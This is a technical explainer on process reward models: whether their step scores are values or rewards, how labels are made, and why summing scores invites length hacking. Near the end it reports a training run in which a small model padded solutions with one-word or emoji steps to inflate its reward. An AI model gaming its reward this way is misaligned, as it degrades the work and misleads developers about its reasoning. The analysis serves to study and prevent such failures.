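# Process reward model scores as values or as rewards, and potential-based shaping

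## Rewards, values and process scores: the terms and a running example

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a language model's written reasoning. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several finished solutions or to steer a search among unfinished ones. Developers also use them as feedback when training a language model by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

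Reinforcement learning distinguishes a reward, which counts towards the total that training maximises, from a value, which predicts how much reward is still to come. A PRM's score often estimates the chance that the reasoning so far will end in the right answer, which makes it a value. But many training setups add up the scores as if each were a reward, so a language model can increase its total by writing more steps. Potential-based shaping, a technique from the 1990s, instead rewards the change in score from one step to the next. Under certain conditions, this does not change which ways of solving the problem are best.

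### Reasoning as a sequence of decisions

A shop sells pens at three for £2 and takes a quarter off any order above £10. A language model asked what 18 pens cost might answer in four lines: 18 pens make six sets of three; six sets cost £12; a quarter of £12 is £3; the order costs £9.

The usual mathematical description of such a process is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and rewards. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) treats the prefix (the question plus the steps written so far) as the state and the next step as the action. After two lines of the pen solution, the state is the question followed by those two lines, and the action is the third line. The action fully determines the next state, which is the old prefix plus the new line. In other settings, such as a robot whose wheels may slip, the same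 action can lead to different states. A state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future, and the prefix meets this requirement because it contains the whole past.

A trace has K steps, s_0 is the bare question, and s_k is the prefix after step k. Step a_k turns s_{k−1} into s_k. The policy π, here the language model itself, gives the probability of each possible next step at each prefix.

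*Hista and Numca* (2026) and *TDRM* (2025) use the same structure but take the action to be a single token, the word fragment a language model generates at one time, instead of a whole step. When the action is a whole step, something has to mark where each step ends, often a line break, as in the work of Setlur and colleagues. The number of steps, K, then depends on the layout, which the language model being trained controls. This is harmless as long as the model isn't given a reward for each step.

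The only true reward in this process is the success reward R, which comes at the end and is 1 if a check finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. Setlur and colleagues check the answer by matching its text against the known answer. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*, use the same 0-or-1 outcome and regard it as the only accurate signal available in this setting. Sutton and Barto (2018) argue for a similar reward in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. They write that a chess program should receive reward only for winning, because if it also received reward for capturing pieces, it might find a way to capture them while losing the game.

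### Reward, return, value and advantage

Let r_k be the reward that arrives with step k. In the basic setting, r_k = 0 for every step before the last, and r_K = R.

The **return** is the sum of all the rewards in a trace, and the **return-to-go** from step k is the sum from that step onward:

G_k = r_k + γ r_{k+1} + γ² r_{k+2} + … + γ^{K−k} r_K

The **discount factor** γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.81. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with reward models, reports that virtually all implementations in his field set γ = 1. He explains that the reward applies to the response as a whole, so discounting would reduce the credit given to early tokens without a principled reason. He thinks discounting may become relevant again for systems that take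 real actions in sequence, such as running code or browsing the web. With γ = 1 and a reward only at the end, the return of a trace and the return-to-go from each of its steps all equal R.

The **value** of a prefix is the expected return-to-go when the policy π writes the rest:

V(s) = the average return-to-go from s under π

When R is the only reward and γ = 1, this average is the probability that a continuation sampled from π at s reaches the right answer. This probability depends on the policy. A strong model may finish correctly from a prefix where a weak one fails, so the same prefix can have a different value for each model.

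The **action value** of a step is the expected return from writing that step and then continuing with π. If the step a leads from prefix s to prefix s′ and earns reward r on the way,

Q(s, a) = r + γ V(s′)

and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the steps that π might write. Now put in the basic setting. Before the last step r = 0, γ = 1, and s′ follows with certainty, so

Q(s, a) = V(s′)

The action value of a step equals the value of the prefix that the step produces. Setlur and colleagues attach a success estimate to the step and call it Q, while Sun and colleagues attach it to the prefix and call it V, so both names refer to the same quantity.

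The last step's action value is R, because the reward arrives with that step. No reward remains after it, so the finished trace has value zero under this convention. Sun and colleagues instead attach the final reward to the final state, which gives the finished trace a value of R. Either convention works for ranking solutions, but the choice matters a good deal when someone builds rewards from differences between values.

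The **advantage** of a step compares its action value with the value of the prefix before it:

Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which before the last step is V(s′) − V(s). Setlur and colleagues call this quantity progress. A step that lifts the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9 has an advantage of 0.1, and a step that leaves the chance where it was has an advantage of zero, however correct it may be. Averaged over the steps that π itself would write, the advantage is always zero, since V(s) is already the average of Q(s, a).

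### How training uses the return

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy gradients. The language model writes a solution, and the training algorithm then changes the model's parameters θ so as to make each step in it more or less likely:

change in θ ∝ sum over k of (G_k − b(s_{k−1})) · ∇ log π(a_k | s_{k−1})

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes step a_k more probable. The bracket is the weight on that direction, so the step becomes more likely if the bracket is positive and less likely if it is negative. The term b is a baseline, any number that depends on the prefix but not on the step chosen there.

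OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its Spinning Up course on reinforcement learning, derives both parts of the bracket. Rewards from before step k are left out because the step cannot affect them. They contribute nothing to the gradient on average, so keeping them only adds noise. The baseline also leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next steps sum to one and an equal push on all of them cancels out on average. A good baseline makes the estimate steadier. With the usual choice, b(s) = V(s), the bracket estimates the advantage.

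The formula has two consequences for process scores. First, a positive number placed in r_9 raises the weight on step 9 and the eight steps before it, because each of their returns-to-go includes it. Second, a forecast of success already serves as the baseline in the formula, where it reduces noise without changing what training maximises. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, trains a separate network to supply this forecast. Moving the same forecast into r_k, however, changes the total reward.

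People want step scores because R alone doesn't show which steps were good. Suppose a solution has nine sound steps and one slip, and ends in a wrong answer. Every step then has the same return-to-go, zero. Some algorithms also use a single baseline for the whole solution. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, for example, samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. If any of the others is right, all ten steps get the same negative weight. *Policy Gradients*, a set of Stanford course notes, describes the return of one trajectory as a noisy estimate of how good each action in it was. The noise averages out over enough samples, since the slip will turn up more often in failures than the sound steps do. But sampling takes a lot of compute, and Lambert notes that the variance is higher when rewards are sparse. On a hard question, all the sampled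 answers may be wrong. Each reward then equals the average of the others, every weight is zero, and the language model learns nothing from that question.

### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM) estimates whether a solution's final answer is correct. Developers train it on solutions whose answers they can check, then use it to rank solutions when the correct answer is unknown. Lambert traces the design to a 2021 paper by Cobbe and colleagues on grade-school maths problems, whose model by default made a prediction after every token rather than once per solution. In the training recipe he describes, every token in a solution is labelled 1 if the solution ended correctly and 0 if not. If a model fits these labels well at a given prefix, its output there is the share of training solutions beginning with that prefix that ended correctly, which is very close to V for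 the policy that generated them. Lambert still distinguishes an ORM from a value function, because an ORM learns offline from a fixed set of labels, whereas a value function learns from fresh samples and follows the policy as it changes.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Its output after step k is the process score p_k, and p_0 is its score for the bare question. In the form Lambert describes as traditional, the PRM predicts one of three labels at the end of each step: −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral, 1 for correct. He adds that these labels concern whether the step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. Human annotators can supply them, at considerable cost. Other developers label each step automatically by how often continuations sampled from it reach the right answer. A model trained on those labels is also called a PRM, but it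 estimates the chance of success instead of the correctness of the step.

### Three solutions to one question

The invented scores below are the example used from here on. A PRM scores the question about the pens, without any solution steps, at p_0 = 0.5. It then scores three solutions.

| Solution | Steps K | Process scores p_1 to p_K | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, then 0.9 six times, then 1.0 | 1 |
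| C | 13 | 0.6 twelve times, then 0.0 | 0 |

Solution A is the four-line answer above. Solution B is the same answer with six restatements added after step 3, such as "so the discount comes to £3". These restatements are padding, meaning steps that are true but bring the answer no nearer. Solution C spends twelve lines working out the prices of other quantities and converting pounds to pence and back, then leaves out the discount and answers £12.

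A developer can treat process scores as forecasts of success or as rewards for steps. As forecasts, the seven scores of 0.9 in solution B are the same estimate repeated seven times, that nine in ten continuations from the current step will succeed. As rewards, they are seven separate amounts. The developer sets r_k = α p_k at each step and adds the success reward R at the end, where the dense weight α determines how much the process scores count relative to R. Potential-based shaping treats the scores as forecasts and uses them as a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. The developer then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for the step from s to s′.

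In their opening chapter, *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto distinguish reward, which is what is good immediately, from value, which is what is good in the long run. Values are predictions of rewards, so without rewards there would be no values. Papers on language models use the terms more loosely. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes reward as arriving when the model produces each step, with the policy maximising the cumulative total. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) writes its PRM as a reward function r and then trains it to approximate Q-values. *TDRM* describes the reward function as assigning an "expected value" to a partial solution. This usage need not cause errors in those works, but it makes the word "reward" in a PRM's name poor evidence of whether its scores are rewards or values. How its developers made the training labels is much better evidence.

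## Finding out what a process score measures

The training labels matter because a PRM learns to output their average. Suppose a PRM can't distinguish between certain prefixes, and a share m of them have the label 1 while the rest have 0. With the usual training loss, cross-entropy, the average loss for an output p is −m log p − (1 − m) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = m. Squared error is also lowest there, so the choice between the two losses doesn't change the target. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) tests both and describes squared error as more sensitive to outliers.

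### Labels for correctness

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of solutions by a version of GPT-4 to problems from MATH, a widely used collection of hard mathematics questions. Annotators marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that was still technically valid. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A PRM that fits these labels estimates the probability that an annotator would accept the step, regardless of the solution's final answer. Annotators could mark all twelve true but aimless lines of solution C positive, or neutral if they thought them poor suggestions. Lightman and colleagues leave open whether to count neutral as positive or negative, and that choice may affect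 how a PRM scores padding.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" stops labelling at the first incorrect step. The score p_k is then the probability that step k is correct given that all earlier steps are, and the product p_1 · p_2 · … · p_K is the probability that the whole solution is free of errors. The paper ranks solutions by this product. Because the PRM is not trained on steps after an error, its scores there are extrapolation.

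Other correctness labels follow different conventions. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) look for the first significant error, meaning a step that is wrong or that rules out the right answer unless someone revises it. Steps before it count as correct and steps after it as incorrect, even if they are true. Under the criteria in *VersaPRM* (2025), a step that repairs an earlier mistake can be GOOD, and a correct but redundant step is only OK. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds reasoning chains from symbolic facts and rules, and labels each step only by whether it is valid given its prefix.

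Many developers ask another language model, rather than people, to judge each step. The PRM then estimates that model's verdict, including its mistakes. *PRO-Step* (2026) used the model QwQ-32B to label reasoning that involves searching for documents. The research team labelled 50 of the traces themselves and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of steps. QwQ-32B's agreement with a frontier model varied by type of step, as measured by kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that give an answer and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the judge had to decide whether a step added useful new information. The last figure is rough because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but it suggests that a judge's labels are a weak guide to whether a step is padding.

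### Labels from sampled continuations

Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced annotators with sampling. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and they estimate it as follows:

1. Take a problem with a known answer and a solution that a language model has written, and cut the solution off after step k.
2. Let a second model, the completer, write N continuations from there, each ending in a final answer.
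3. Count how many of the N answers are right. The soft label is this number divided by N. The hard label is 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 if none is.
4. Do the same for every other step, and train the PRM on the labels.

Two models each generated 15 solutions per problem for the dataset. The completer was LLemma-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and N was 8. The resulting dataset had about 170,000 labelled solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and 270,000 to problems from MATH.

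The soft label is an unbiased estimate of V(s_k), the value of the prefix when the completer writes the rest, so a PRM that fits soft labels estimates this value. Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method at about the same time in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, and they call the number of successful completions an estimate of expected return. A single soft label is noisy, with a standard deviation of √(V(1 − V)/N), or 0.18 for V = 0.5 and N = 8, but the errors average out to zero over many similar prefixes.

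The hard label has a different average. One continuation fails with probability 1 − V. All N continuations are independent, so they all fail with probability (1 − V)^N, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − V)^N

A PRM that fits hard labels estimates this number. Some developers require more than one success before they label a step 1, which changes the target again:

| Completer's success rate V | Average soft label | Average label if 1 success in 8 is enough | Average label if the step needs 4 in 8 |
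|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With eight completions per prefix, the ordinary hard label gives a score of 0.94 (1 − 0.7⁸) to a prefix from which the completer fails seven times in ten. Setlur and colleagues give the same formula for the success rate of a policy that samples several solutions and has a perfect checker choose among them. In effect, a hard-label score estimates how often the completer would succeed with eight attempts and a perfect checker.

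Solution A has scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 before its last step. If they come from soft labels, they are the completer's chances of success. If they come from hard labels with N = 8, solving the formula for V gives chances of 0.11, 0.18 and 0.25.

The hard score still rises whenever V rises, so the same prefix scores highest with hard or soft labels. This may be part of why Shao and colleagues found no substantial difference between verifiers trained on the two kinds of label. They used hard labels because they could then train a language model on two words, one for "has potential" and one for "no potential".

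Sums and differences of scores, however, depend on whether the labels are hard or soft. Suppose V = 0.3, and the completer's next step leads with equal probability to a prefix with V = 0.1 or one with V = 0.5. The average soft score stays at 0.3, but the hard score falls from 0.94 to an average of 0.78, because the hard score flattens out near 1 as V increases. With hard labels, the average change in score is therefore negative even when the completer itself generates the steps, whereas a true advantage would average zero.

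### Whose success the score predicts

A Monte Carlo score depends on the completer, just as a value depends on the policy. Shao and colleagues used their method to train LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning, but they generated the labels with LLemma-7B. The scores therefore estimated LLemma-7B's chance of success rather than that of the model being trained.

A strong completer can give a wrong step a high score. Suppose the third line of the pen solution reads "a quarter of £12 is £4". The completer may recalculate the discount and reach £9 in seven of eight continuations. The wrong line then gets a soft label of 0.875 and a hard label of 1. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) show a real case in which the sixth step contains an obvious error and the completer still gets the right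 answer. They also sampled 1,000 steps from PRM800K and found that some steps annotators had marked as wrong led to at least one correct answer.

Conversely, a weak completer can cause a correct line to be labelled 0. After the correct line "six sets cost £12", it may omit the discount and answer £12 in all eight continuations. Both labels for that line are then 0.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, measured both effects on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. They used four completers of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, sampled eight continuations after each step, and took the first step from which no continuation succeeded as the error. The completers placed the error too early mostly on questions they could rarely solve from scratch. The stronger Qwen completer's late placements were concentrated on questions it usually solved,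 where it could repair mistakes, while the Llama completer's were spread more evenly.

Estimates of how often hard labels agree with human ones vary widely. Shao and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer with N = 4 agreed with theirs 86% of the time. Agreement fell when they raised N, as expected from the formula. If a completer repairs a wrong step one time in twenty, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 0.19 at N = 4, 0.34 at N = 8 and 0.96 at N = 64.

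*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower agreement, between 61% and 67%, for seven completers on the PRM800K test set. Size didn't improve agreement. A general model with 32 billion parameters matched the annotators' labels on 63% of steps, and a mathematics model with 1.5 billion matched them on 66%. The earlier figure comes from a small sample of easier problems, and PRM800K was built to favour wrong solutions that look convincing, so the lower range is probably the better guide for hard problems.

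### Human, judge and Monte Carlo labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, directly compared the main kinds of label in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They labelled 860,000 model-written solutions twice, once with hard Monte Carlo labels from eight continuations per step and once with verdicts from a 72-billion-parameter judge model. They trained a PRM on each set of labels, then two more for comparison, one on PRM800K and one on Math-Shepherd's published data.

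One test was ProcessBench, where a PRM has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there isn't one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a PRM can't do well by calling everything sound. In the other test, best-of-8 selection, a model wrote eight solutions to each problem and the PRM picked one, which was graded only on its final answer.

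| Training labels | Samples | ProcessBench, average F1 | Best-of-8, average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The model trained on human labels was best at finding errors, even though it had less than a third of the data. The comparison between the judge's labels and the new Monte Carlo labels best isolates the effect of the labels, because both sets cover the same solutions. PRM800K, the human-labelled set, differs in its solutions as well as its labels.

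The detailed results fit the idea that Monte Carlo labels measure something other than correctness. On easy GSM8K problems, the PRM trained on the new Monte Carlo labels had the highest F1 of the four PRMs, 74.0 compared with 68.2 for the one trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, which is much harder, it recognised only 54% of the sound solutions as sound, compared with 86% for the PRM trained on human labels. On hard problems, a completer often fails even when it starts from a correct prefix, and its labels then mark correct steps as wrong.

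Best-of-8 selection gave a different order, though the four results lie within 1.6 points of each other. All four are below the 66.2 scored by taking the most common answer. One reason for the different order is that a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. ProcessBench has 521 such solutions. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in an average of 3.8% of them, and the PRM trained on human labels in 38.2%. But in best-of-8 selection, a PRM that marks down such a solution may lose a point for it.

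The rule for combining step scores also matters. Zhang's team multiplied them, as Lightman's team had done. Multiplying makes sense when each score is the probability that a step is correct, but Monte Carlo scores are successive forecasts of the same event. Solution B only adds padding to solution A, and both end with a score of 1.0, but the product is 0.43 for A and 0.23 for B. When Zhang's team used only the last score, selection improved for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels and got worse for those trained on human or judge labels.

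### Noise or a different quantity

The Qwen team conclude that a PRM and a value model are different things. A PRM should determine whether the current step is correct, which doesn't depend on what happens later. A value model predicts whether the solution will succeed. On this view, Monte Carlo labelling trains a PRM on a value model's target, and a soft label of 0.6 on a correct step is noise.

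Their later experiments give this some support. They kept only the solutions where the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on the first error's location, about 40% of the 860,000. A PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. In a larger dataset filtered the same way, hard labels clearly beat soft ones, and requiring more successes for a positive label made results worse. These experiments tested finding errors and picking finished solutions, so they don't show that training on hard labels produces better forecasts.

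Setlur and colleagues, by contrast, think step scores should help a model reach the right answer. Judging each step's correctness may not be the best way to do this, they argue, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to a solution. On this view, a PRM should predict success. But they don't think the prediction itself should be the reward for a step, because it gives the step credit for the prefix it started from. In their example, a search that keeps the partial solutions with the highest values retains a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05, because it began from a promising prefix, and drops another that raises the chance by 0.20.

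The dispute is partly about what the name PRM should mean. The substantive part depends on what the scores are used for. A developer who wants to catch bad reasoning behind right answers needs correctness scores, and Monte Carlo scores are poor at detecting such reasoning. For a developer deciding whether to continue an unfinished solution, the high score after the £4 slip is accurate if the model does correct the slip.

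*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* sets out conditions under which the two aims agree. Suppose the solution is correct so far and the next step will be wrong with probability e. Write V_right and V_wrong for the chances of success after a right and a wrong next step. The value before the step is their weighted average:

V_before = (1 − e) V_right + e V_wrong

If a step goes wrong with probability e, a right step raises the value by e(V_right − V_wrong), and a wrong one lowers it by (1 − e)(V_right − V_wrong). With e = 0.1, V_right = 0.9 and V_wrong = 0.1, the value before the step is 0.82, so a right step adds 0.08 and a wrong one subtracts 0.72. A restatement that nobody could get wrong has e = 0 and adds nothing.

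The paper's theorem extends this to whole solutions, where values rise along correct steps and fall along wrong ones, with a large gap between the two groups. The theorem assumes an ideal policy that is much more likely to take a right step than a wrong one from a correct prefix, and more likely to succeed from a correct prefix than from a wrong one. If the completer repairs nearly every mistake, V_right and V_wrong are almost equal and the large gap disappears.

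The PRM in that paper, called PQM, learns this order by comparing steps within a solution. Its score is defined as the log-odds of success, log(V/(1 − V)), which is 0 at V = 0.5 and 2.2 at V = 0.9. The comparisons determine the order of the scores but not their level, so a developer has to calibrate the scores before reading them as probabilities. When used to select among Llama-3-70B-Instruct's solutions to 500 MATH problems, PQM reached 51.4% accuracy, compared with 39.8% for PRMs trained as classifiers.

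Much of the 2025 and 2026 work on label noise takes correctness as the target and adjusts Monte Carlo labels towards it. This improves error detection, but the adjusted scores are no longer plain forecasts of success.

Xie and colleagues use a language model to check whether a successful continuation explicitly corrects the step it started from. If it does, they count it as a failure, so the label reflects the chance of success without correcting that step. This raised average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. A second stage, which replaces labels that differ strongly from the PRM's own predictions, raised it to 57.4.

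To make labels from weak and strong completers comparable, Ding and colleagues divide the completer's success rate after a step by its success rate on the bare question, and cap the result at 1. In the pen example p_0 is 0.5, so scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 would all become 1 and no longer show the progress from one step to the next. They apply this method only to steps near the suspected error and use hard labels elsewhere. Together with other changes to the data and training, the method raised F1 from 19.9 to 59.1.

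Other methods label a step by comparing it with an earlier prefix. Sun, Du and colleagues label a step correct if the estimated success rate is still more than half the rate for the question alone. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) usually compares a step with the prefix just before it. The researchers checked 450 of its labels by hand and changed 46, or about 10%.

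Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, label steps without sampling continuations for each one. They measure how much a step raises a model's log-probability of the correct answer compared with several wrong ones, so a redundant step gets a low label. Using the same 80,000 solutions, they compared PRMs trained on these labels, on soft Monte Carlo labels, and on Monte Carlo labels with a measure of progress added. On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement, the PRMs scored 58.8 with the new labels, 38.8 with Monte Carlo and 49.6 with Monte Carlo plus progress. The new labels are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a typical step at 0.5, but they aren't probabilities of success.

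### Tests for a trained PRM

A developer who can't find out how a PRM's labels were made can still test its scores. The most informative test is to compare them with continuations, or rollouts, from the model that will be trained. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) shows the basic procedure on a small arithmetic problem. It cuts the solution off after each step and has Llama-3-8B write 10 completions from each cutoff.

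One solution isn't enough to judge calibration. A developer can collect several hundred prefixes from different problems, sample eight continuations from each, and group the prefixes by score. A group of 50 prefixes has 400 continuations, so the standard error of its success rate is at most 0.025. For each group, the developer can then compare the average score with the share of continuations that succeed and the share of prefixes with at least one success in eight. If the average score matches the share of continuations, the PRM is a value estimate for this model. If it matches the share of prefixes, the scores behave like hard labels with N = 8. If it matches neither, the scores may still be forecasts for a different completer, and the developer can repeat the test with that completer if it is known. Scores that stay near 1 on correct steps, even when the model rarely succeeds from them,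 suggest correctness labels.

The prefixes should include the bare question. Step labels don't cover it, so its score, p_0, may be meaningless even when the later scores are well calibrated. The test also needs repeating during training, because the model's success rate changes while the PRM stays the same.

Small edits to a solution help to separate correctness from forecasting. Suppose the first two lines of the pen solution are in place, and the developer adds one of the following:

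| Added text | Score for correctness | Forecast of success | Score for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So the six sets come to £12" | High, unless the labels mark down redundant steps | Stays about the same | About zero |
| "A quarter of £12 is £4" | Low | Falls only as far as the completer fails to repair the slip | Negative by the same amount |
| The £4 line, then "No, £12 divided by 4 is £3" | High for the second line if labels concern single steps, low if everything after an error counts as wrong | Returns to about its earlier level or above | Positive for the second line |

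The restatement matters most for anyone who plans to use the scores in training. A high score for it is correct both as a judgement of the step and as a forecast, so the developer has to look at the change from the previous score to tell whether the step helped. Adding several restatements in a row is also worth trying, since a forecast that rises with each one is responding to length or style.

The error test works best with two mistakes, one that the model usually repairs and one that it doesn't, as measured by rollouts. A correctness score should drop after both, and a forecast mainly after the second. Scores after a recovery are harder to interpret. PRM800K has no labels beyond the first error, and the Qwen team likewise removed all steps after the first one labelled 0. Such data contains few recoveries or none, so a low score after one may only reflect that gap.

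## What goes wrong when process scores are added up

Suppose a developer has compared a PRM's scores with sampled continuations and found that they match, so that from a prefix scored 0.6, the model being trained reaches the right answer six times in ten. The developer then sets the reward for each step to r_k = α p_k and adds the success reward R at the end. This looks natural because reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards and the PRM supplies one number per step.

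But each score is already a forecast of whether the finished answer will be right. In the pen solution, the forecast is 0.8 after line 2 and 0.9 after line 3. The second forecast updates the first, so their sum, 1.7, isn't the chance of anything. Similarly, if the forecast on each day from Monday to Friday gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, the sum of 4.5 isn't the expected number of rainy Saturdays, because all five forecasts are about the same day.

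In reinforcement learning terms, this confuses values with rewards. A value represents the sum of all later rewards. If a developer uses values as rewards, the return becomes a sum of those sums, and the final success is counted once per step.

### What the sum measures

A short calculation shows what training maximises in this case. Assume that the scores are calibrated for the current policy, so that p_k = E[R | s_k], the average of R over the ways the policy might continue from s_k. The number of steps K may differ from trace to trace. Write 1[k ≤ K] for a quantity that is 1 if the trace has a k-th step and 0 if it ended earlier. Then

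E[p_1 + … + p_K] = Σ_k E[ 1[k ≤ K] · E[R | s_k] ] = Σ_k E[ 1[k ≤ K] · R ] = E[K · R]

The second equality holds because a prefix s_k shows that the trace reached step k. The third holds because the indicators add up to K. On average, the summed scores therefore equal success multiplied by the number of steps. Including the success reward, the expected total is E[(1 + αK) · R].

The equality holds on average but not for single traces. Solution C has twelve lines at 0.6. If its thirteenth line gives the right answer six times in ten, the scores add up to 8.2 after a success and 7.2 after a failure. The average is 7.8, or 13 × 0.6, as the formula requires. With R added at α = 1, the total is 9.2 for a success and 7.2 for a failure. Four more lines at 0.6 would add 2.4, which is more than the difference of 2 between success and failure.

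If every trace has the same number of steps n, adding up the scores does no harm on average, because the expected total is the success rate multiplied by a constant. The expected return-to-go from step j, counting only the process scores, is E[(K − j + 1) · R | s_j]. With K fixed at n, this is the step's chance of success multiplied by n − j + 1, which is the same for every candidate step at that point. Early steps therefore get larger weights in the policy gradient than late ones, but among candidates for the same step, those that make success more likely still get larger weights.

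When a language model writes its own line breaks, K isn't fixed, so training favours long correct solutions over short correct ones and can favour length over correctness. At α = 1, a policy that writes four steps and is right 90% of the time has an expected total of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. A policy that writes ten steps needs to be right only 41% of the time to match it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes PRMs as more prone to length hacking than outcome rewards and attributes this to the high variance of step-wise optimisation. But the expected total favours length even without noise, so variance can't be the whole explanation.

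If the scores stay calibrated for the current policy, a policy that always fails can't raise its total by writing more. A calibrated PRM would score all its prefixes 0, so E[K · R] = 0 however much it writes. But developers usually train a PRM once and then leave it unchanged, which removes this safeguard. Suppose the language model drifts into writing solutions like C every time. Its true chance of success after each of the twelve lines is now 0, but the PRM still gives 0.6, because the completer that produced its labels would have recovered from there. A PRM that was wrong from the start can also give positive scores to solutions that always fail.

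The running example shows both effects:

| Solution | Steps | Sum of process scores | R | Total at α = 1 | Total at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, four-line answer | 4 | 3.3 | 1 | 4.3 | 1.66 |
| B, the same with padding | 10 | 8.7 | 1 | 9.7 | 2.74 |
| C, long and wrong | 13 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 | 1.44 |

At α = 1, the wrong solution earns more than the concise correct one, and five more lines scoring 0.6 each would take it past solution B as well. The wrong solution's last line, which gives the wrong answer, scores 0.0, so it subtracts nothing from the earlier lines' total. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the general problem that when training adds up step rewards, a few high ones can compensate for incorrect steps.

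Lowering α only partly solves the problem. Solution B beats solution A at any positive α. Solution C falls behind A at α = 0.2, but adding two more lines that score 0.6 each puts it ahead again. Even at α = 0.05, a wrong solution with 39 such lines earns more than A. A discount factor of 0.9 would limit the total from an endless run of 0.6s to 6, but that is still more than A can earn at α = 1, and most language-model training doesn't use discounting.

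### Training on summed scores

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early, detailed account of what happens in practice. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, with PPO on mathematics questions and tested it on MATH. A correct answer earned 5 and each process score had a weight of 1, the same balance as α = 0.2 in the table above. They also subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour, a common precaution.

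They made the PRM's labels with the Math-Shepherd method. The larger Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question, and they kept only the questions with both right and wrong answers. They then used the same model as the completer to produce hard labels, with N = 8.

Such labels overstate the small model's chances in two ways. First, the completer is the stronger model. Before any of this training, it solved 48% of the MATH test problems when sampled, while the small model solved 17%. Second, the hard label raises the estimate further, to above 0.99 on average for a prefix from which the completer succeeds 48% of the time. Many scores were therefore likely to be near 1, even on prefixes that the small model would usually fail to finish correctly, and the sum of such scores is close to the number of steps.

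During training, the solutions became much longer and the number of steps rose sharply. Many steps were short and didn't help solve the problem, and eventually some contained only a single word or an emoji. One solution, to a problem about the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, began with "Understand pattern", which the PRM scored at 0.98, and "Find known numbers", at 0.97. Steps near the end included "ready", at 0.12, and "nothing", at 0.13. The solution's return was 146.42. Since no score exceeds 1 and the success reward adds at most 5, it must have had at least 142 steps.

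The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set. For greedy accuracy, the model always takes the most likely next token, and for sampled accuracy, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Training reward | Greedy (%) | Sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success reward alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Success reward + one ORM score at the end | 30.57 | 27.12 |
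| Success reward + summed process scores, epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
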